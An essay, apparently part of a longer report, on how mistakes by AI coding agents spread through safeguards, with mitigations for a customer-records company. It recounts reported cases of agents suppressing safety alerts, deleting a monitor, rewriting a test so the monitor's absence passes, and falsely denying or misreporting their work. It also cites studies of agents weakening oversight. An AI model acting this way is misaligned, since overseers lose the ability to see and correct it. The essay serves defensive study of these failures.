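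The company is better off than Thompson's reader in another respect, because a development agent's handler is source code. A deliberate gap has to appear somewhere in the text, and a short script has few places to hide one. Wheeler's method would not catch the original mistake, because it shows only that a program matches its source. The first handler matches its source, and merge_records is missing from both.

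## How development errors spread through safeguards

Suppose the company releases the first handler, which checks only delete_record, and nobody notices for two weeks that it doesn't check merges. During those weeks, the customer-service agent will probably merge a few records without approval. Other agents may copy the handler's list of tools, write tests that match it, or save its mistake as a lesson for later sessions. Correcting the original handler won't correct those copies, tests, or saved lessons.

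The most direct evidence on how such errors spread comes from OpenAI, which described two of its own agents weakening safety tooling during ordinary coding tasks. The other studies cover ordinary code or analyse safeguards from documents.

### Two weeks with a flawed check

Suppose the customer-service agent handles 200 sessions a day and merges two records without approval in one session in 500. Over 14 days, 2,800 sessions run under the flawed check, so the expected number of unguarded merges is 2,800/500, or 5.6. If someone corrects the handler after seven days, the number of sessions and the expected number of merges both halve. The chance of at least one unguarded merge in $n$ sessions is $1-(1-1/500)^n$.

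| Time until the correction | Sessions | Expected unguarded merges | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 200 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 7 days | 1,400 | 2.8 | 94% |
| 14 days | 2,800 | 5.6 | Over 99% |

Fixing the handler a week sooner halves the expected losses but barely changes the chance of losing something. The company would have to fix it within 346 sessions, or less than two days, to have a better than even chance of losing nothing.

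The exposure lasts until the fix takes effect, so it includes the time needed to report the gap, agree on a fix and release it. Taking merge_records away from the agent ends the exposure sooner, but the company still has to search its logs for every merge since the release date.

### One list in several handlers

The marketing team's agent and a billing agent can also remove customer records. A development agent that writes handlers for them will probably start from the existing handler and copy its list of tools. A reviewer who compares the billing handler with the two older ones will then find that all three agree, so the copies seem to support each other. The Gradient Institute's report on multi-agent risks warns that agents tend to accept what other agents give them. Johnson's empty hook stub, copied from a sibling project, is a real example of a faulty safeguard file spreading this way.

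Suppose each of the three agents runs 200 sessions a day with the same rate of merges. If the company corrects the customer-service handler after seven days but doesn't find the two copies until a week later, the expected number of unguarded merges is 2.8 + 5.6 + 5.6, or 14. If all three handlers read one shared list, correcting that list on the seventh day fixes all three, and the expected number is 8.4.

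A shared list is therefore better here, but it also spreads new mistakes faster. If someone adds merge_records to a shared list of safe tools, three safeguards stop protecting against it at once. A change to the list needs at least as much review as the most sensitive handler that reads it.

Searching the code for existing copies of an error is unreliable because agents often rename or rearrange code as they copy it. It is safer to have every agent with database access attempt the same unapproved merge on a test copy of the database, with the agent's own safeguard switched on.

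### A wrong lesson in the rule file

Teams often save lessons from one session in a file that later sessions load, such as CLAUDE.md. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* describes a system for doing this, which Aggarwal and Ghalaty followed for four weeks on a platform of more than 35 services. When an engineer accepts a reviewer's comment and thinks the mistake could recur elsewhere, the engineer turns the comment into a rule. Agents also go through a checklist before they submit code.

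The file grew from 5 behavioural rules to 18, plus at least 15 coding standards and a 15-item checklist. Aggarwal and Ghalaty tracked nine kinds of mistake, including one that left a new network client off a security list. None recurred in 74 "session-exposures" after the team added the relevant rule.

The 74 exposures are weaker evidence than they seem. They come from only 11 sessions, each counted once for every rule already in the file. Only four of the sessions were mainly for writing code, and an agent investigating an outage has little opportunity to repeat a coding mistake. The study also had no comparison group without the rules, so Aggarwal and Ghalaty don't claim that the rules caused the result.

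Aggarwal and Ghalaty also found that a rule added through one tool immediately took effect in sessions run through another. This is convenient when the rule is right, but they warn that a wrong rule amplifies errors because every session treats it as authoritative. For example, a session might look into a complaint about a blocked merge and save the lesson "merging is a kind of editing and needs no approval" to the shared file. The agents that write, review and test code the next day would all load that sentence. They may have separate permissions and run on models from different companies, but the shared rule would still correlate their errors.

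They rely on human reviewers to keep wrong rules out, and say the rules come only from accepted review comments. But by their own count, 7 of the first 18 rules came from human reviewers, 4 from automated review bots, 4 from what they call self-discovery and 3 from errors in production. Changes to the file do go through pull requests, so a person has a chance to stop a bad rule.

The framework has no procedure for removing a wrong rule from the file. Engineers refine a rule in place if it is too broad or too narrow, and a specific rule absorbs a general one that overlaps with it. In the only real conflict, one rule required agents to close every resource of a certain type after use, while another prohibited them from closing network clients that came from a shared factory. The team found the contradiction in a code review and narrowed the first rule. But a wrong rule that contradicts nothing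 else in the file could stay there indefinitely, because the automated checks look for missing sections, badly formed entries and old dates but don't test whether a rule is correct.

A company that uses such a file for safeguards should let a rule's owner withdraw it, and give each rule a date by which the owner must confirm it or let it lapse. Deleting the sentence about merges leaves the handlers and tests that agents wrote under it in place, so someone also has to find the changes made while the rule was in the file and review them again. It would also help to restrict what agents may add. They can record that a tool returns its arguments in an unexpected format, but only the manager should record what counts as a deletion.

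### Tests and documents as the standard for "normal"

An agent may document merge_records as a tool that "updates customer details by combining two records". A tester agent reads this, treats the tool as an editing tool, and writes a test that expects merges to go through without approval. When another agent corrects the handler months later so that it blocks unapproved merges, the test fails and makes the correction look like a bug.

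Agents read the existing code, tests and documents before they write more, so each round adds agent-written material to the standard that people and agents use to judge the next round. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern codebase saturation. If the agents have a consistent bias, it ends up in the tests that ought to catch it.

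The study examines a typical AI laboratory whose coding agents work on the laboratory's own software. It applies three methods from safety engineering, a field that grew up around industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) takes the documents in which an organisation sets out how it means to control a system, and looks for missing parts, such as a decision that nobody is assigned to make.
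- Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) maps who controls what and what feedback they get. For each control action, the analyst asks what harm could follow if it is missing, if someone takes it when they shouldn't, if it comes too early or too late, or if it lasts too long or too short a time.
- The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) assumes that every part works as designed, and looks for ways in which ordinary variation in several parts could add up to harm.

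Carlucci and colleagues identified saturation through the FRAM analysis. That method normally requires watching people work, but they had only public documents, such as the companies' safety frameworks and risk reports. They also used language models to generate some of the scenarios and patterns, which they then checked. They describe the results as candidates for a company to test against its own records. The study therefore gives good reasons to think that errors could spread in these ways, but no evidence of how often they do.

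A second FRAM pattern concerns the human reviewer, who usually receives the agent's code and explanation together. After reading that a handler "requires approval for every deletion", the reviewer checks whether the code matches that description and may never ask which tools can delete. Carlucci and colleagues call this rationale-anchored review and argue that even a careful reviewer with plenty of time is susceptible to it, though they didn't measure the effect. Their argument is consistent with METR's experience with a model that adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it read.

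Like the tester, the reviewer can start with the rule and the tool documentation and read the agent's explanation last. The company needs at least one standard that development agents can't edit, to guard against saturation. Either the manager's decided cases or the comparison of the database before and after a session would work.

### Gradual drift and late warnings

Safeguards can also weaken without any single mistake. In what Carlucci and colleagues call correlated control drift, a team grants exceptions to permissions one at a time and removes monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The number of reviewers stays the same while agents submit more and more code. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but they all loosen control because they respond to the same pressure to work faster and get fewer alerts.

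When several safeguards weaken together, the combined effect can be much larger than the change in any one of them. Suppose unapproved merges have to get past four independent layers, each of which misses 10% of them. One merge in 10,000 gets through. If each layer's miss rate drifts up to 30%, about one in 123 gets through, which is 81 times as many. Someone who looked at only one layer would see its miss rate triple.

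The STECA analysis suggests that nobody may be responsible for reviewing the combined effect of changes. Code review examines them one at a time. The public documents describe access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated tests and sandboxes in some detail, but don't specify who maintains the policies behind them. The documents name someone who can widen a model's internal use before an audit is complete, but don't name anyone who can narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues note that such people may well exist inside the companies.

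One recommendation is that companies track operational figures over time, such as the number and age of permission exceptions, the volume of agent-written changes per reviewer, and the time from an alert to an intervention. A small company could do this in an hour each quarter with a spreadsheet.

The time from alert to intervention matters because a correct decision can come too late. In one failure from the STPA analysis, a safety team stops an agent only after the harm is done, because the alert waited in a queue or the team needed permission to act. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that reviews a session after it has ended, so a warning may arrive after the code is in the codebase. Carlucci and colleagues, who read the companies' documents as outsiders, also noted gaps in what monitoring and review cover.

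The documents give a review delay of 30 minutes for OpenAI. At 200 sessions a day, the customer-service agent would start about four sessions in that time, far fewer than during a two-week gap. The delay would matter much more if one session could merge hundreds of records.

### A monitor tuned to the previous model

Replacing a model can make a monitor less effective overnight, whereas drift takes months. The company may have tuned the monitor on the old model's sessions, including how that model described its plans and which tools it preferred. A new model may word things differently or use another tool to clear up duplicate accounts. The monitor then flags fewer sessions, so the new model appears safer.

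A drop in flags is therefore hard to interpret. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Flags would also halve if the behaviour stayed the same and the monitor caught 40% of violations instead of 80%. Astra also did better in separate tests of whether it respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope, which is further evidence of improvement. At the same time, eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's written reasoning had become less useful for monitoring in OpenAI's evaluations.

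To separate them, a company can retest the monitor before switching models. It replays a set of known violations as the new model would carry them out and counts how many the monitor flags. In the meantime, Carlucci and colleagues sensibly propose that if a model's abilities exceed what the safeguards were set up for, the company should either upgrade the safeguards or limit the model to work they still cover.

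A handler with a fixed list is less sensitive to the change of model because it returns the same verdict whichever model makes the call, but its gaps may matter more. If the new model merges records in one session in 100, the same flawed handler lets through 28 merges in two weeks.

### An instruction that silenced an alert

In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its coding agents weakened the monitoring of AI misbehaviour. The report appeared on the company's Alignment Research Blog, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* (2026). Both agents were doing routine engineering, rather than working on an attack or a test of their loyalty.

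Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives the fullest account in English. On 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employee feedback from Slack into evaluation tasks, and told it not to post anything in Slack. When the monitor held up the work, the agent first concluded that this instruction didn't apply to automatic safety alerts, and a subagent it had delegated work to agreed. The first agent then reversed its position and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but they no longer reached a person. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

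Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was copying part of a program from an existing example. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When Astra handed the job to a subagent, it weakened the instruction, saying to keep the monitoring "as appropriate" to the example, and both agents then took the phrase as permission to leave the monitor out. They also replaced the test that required monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent, so the new version would pass. Astra didn't mention the monitor when it reported that the work was done, and when the user asked, it denied removing the monitor.

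The second case combines several of the ways errors spread. The agents treated an example as the standard, lost part of an instruction when they handed over the work, and rewrote a test to fit the result. OpenAI said the agents "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken" the safeguards, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

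OpenAI detected both cases on the day they happened, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). In the customer example, same-day detection would limit the expected loss to 0.4 merges. But neither case reached the severity level that immediately pages OpenAI's security team, and no system stopped either run automatically. OpenAI had also seen several earlier cases in which an agent started a new deployment without monitoring.

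OpenAI has since changed Auto-Review, an automated check that it requires for all internal use of Codex. The check was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures, and now has specific instructions to detect and block attempts to disable the monitoring. OpenAI also plans to require a documented safety case for how it monitors each category of work, and to shut down automatically any work that falls short. The second measure seems stronger because it is based on whether monitoring is present, not on recognising every way an agent might remove it.

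The customer-records company could lose an alert just as easily. Suppose the handler notifies the manager of each blocked removal, and someone asks a development agent to "stop all the notifications" that customers are complaining about. The agent also switches off the manager's alerts. The handler still blocks removals, but the manager hears nothing and assumes no one has attempted any. A separate script can prevent this misunderstanding by attempting an unapproved removal of a dummy record every morning and raising an alarm if no alert arrives.

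Some evidence suggests that such behaviour is uncommon but not extremely rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used detailed automated judges on 8,600 real transcripts from internal use and a public dataset called SWE-chat. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, the agent severely weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. At that rate, a team with 50 coding sessions a day would have about one such case daily, though SWE-chat users may not resemble that team.

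In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 GitHub issues about widely used coding tools and models. All arose in ordinary use without an attacker, and 326 were of high or critical severity. In one, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 only to add new code. The agent changed a configuration file, which stopped the system from starting, and then wrongly claimed to have restored it. The reports come from people who had a reason to complain, so they are weak evidence of how often agents fail. But more than 65% of the failures occurred during bug fixing or set-up and configuration, and agents do both kinds of work when they maintain handlers.

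### A hazard-analysis tool applied to itself

Development agents can introduce errors into safeguards, so a company might ask a model to look for weaknesses in its own safeguard process. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tried something similar. They built a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA, then gave the tool a description of itself.

An ordinary program controls the structure of the analysis. It creates one slot for every combination of a controller, a control action and one of the four ways in which an action can be unsafe. The model has to fill the slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't quietly skip one. For the customer-records handler, the action would be "block an unapproved removal", and the four slots might read as follows:

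| Type of unsafe action | Possible entry for the handler |
|---|---|
| Missing | It doesn't block a merge |
| Taken when it shouldn't be | It blocks a deletion that an employee has approved |
| Too early or too late | Its verdict comes after the harness has stopped waiting |
| Too short or too long | A temporary block ends before anyone has repaired the handler |

The researchers applied STPA to AI-assisted safety tools in general and derived eight principles for governing them, such as logging every call to a model, recording the exact model version, and holding back a report that contains unresolved errors. They then checked how many of the eight appeared in the tool's analysis of itself. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini covered three. The stronger pair also covered all eight for a second tool, an assistant that reviews code. When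 the weaker pair analysed three hardware systems under the same full set of principles, it covered none.

Tetteh and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the stronger models recovered the principles from the tool's design alone, because the models' instructions contained all eight principles at the time. Better evidence that models can find these hazards unaided comes from a run in which the two weaker models were given no principles and still covered six of the eight. In an earlier trial, coverage seemed to jump once the models received the full set of principles, but the researchers report that the jump disappeared when they repeated the comparison under controlled settings.

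The measurements are also rough. A program looked for keywords, and a longer description of the same tool produced more matches. No safety engineers have scored the analyses, so nobody knows how many real hazards the tool missed.

A separate test supports the researchers' 21 principles for how the tool should write analyses, such as not inventing standards. With these principles, the model's average score on 20 requests meant to provoke bad analyses rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. Adding the eight governance principles made no measurable difference. This is unsurprising because they concern logs and releases, not the text of an answer.

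This kind of self-examination can reveal common faults, such as a process without a log or an unrecorded model version, and finding them is worth the small effort. It can't show that the analysis is complete, because the program creates slots only for the actions on its list. If the description of the customer database leaves out merge_records, every slot can be full and the analysis will still omit that action.

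### Honest error and deliberate sabotage

All of these errors can spread without anyone intending harm. FRAM assumes that no one deliberately tries to defeat the controls, and Carlucci and colleagues warn that their patterns don't cover an agent that does. Apollo Research is concerned about such an agent, a misaligned model that could pass its misalignment on to its successor.

According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI is still trying to determine whether the models in its two cases followed instructions too eagerly or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguard, so they hadn't simply forgotten it, but each had an instruction it could interpret broadly enough to permit what it did. Astra's false denial is weaker evidence of intent than it sounds, because coding agents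 also often give false reports about ordinary work.

To find out why agents drop monitors, OpenAI plans to build paired evaluations, rerun the agents many times from the same point, and examine the models' internal activity. The evaluations in each pair will presumably differ in whether the part at risk is a monitor or something harmless. If agents drop monitors much more often than comparable parts, misunderstanding is a less likely explanation.

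A company with a customer database can't run most of these tests, but many of its defences work whatever the cause.

| Defence | Honest error | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer rules, with reasons for each safeguard | Helps | Helps little |
| Review by a second model | Helps if the models make different mistakes | Uncertain |
| No write access to alerts, monitors or their tests for the agents they cover | Helps | Helps, as long as the agents can't obtain other credentials |
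| Comparing the database before and after each session | Helps | Helps |
| A daily removal attempt that must raise an alert | Helps | Helps |
| A record of which session and model wrote each change | Speeds up the repair | Shows which other work is suspect |

If the budget is small, the measures in the middle rows should come first. They depend on permissions and results, so they work even if nobody can explain an agent's behavior. The separate script and the comparison must run under accounts that no development agent can use.

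The cause matters more after an incident. If a development agent left out merges by mistake, the company should look for the same mistake elsewhere, starting with copied lists and anything written under the same rule. If the agent may have done it on purpose, its other work could contain different faults, so the company would need to have people or an unrelated model recheck everything the agent wrote for the safeguards. While the cause is unknown, the wider search is safer for code that protects live records, and it shouldn't take long for a few short handlers.
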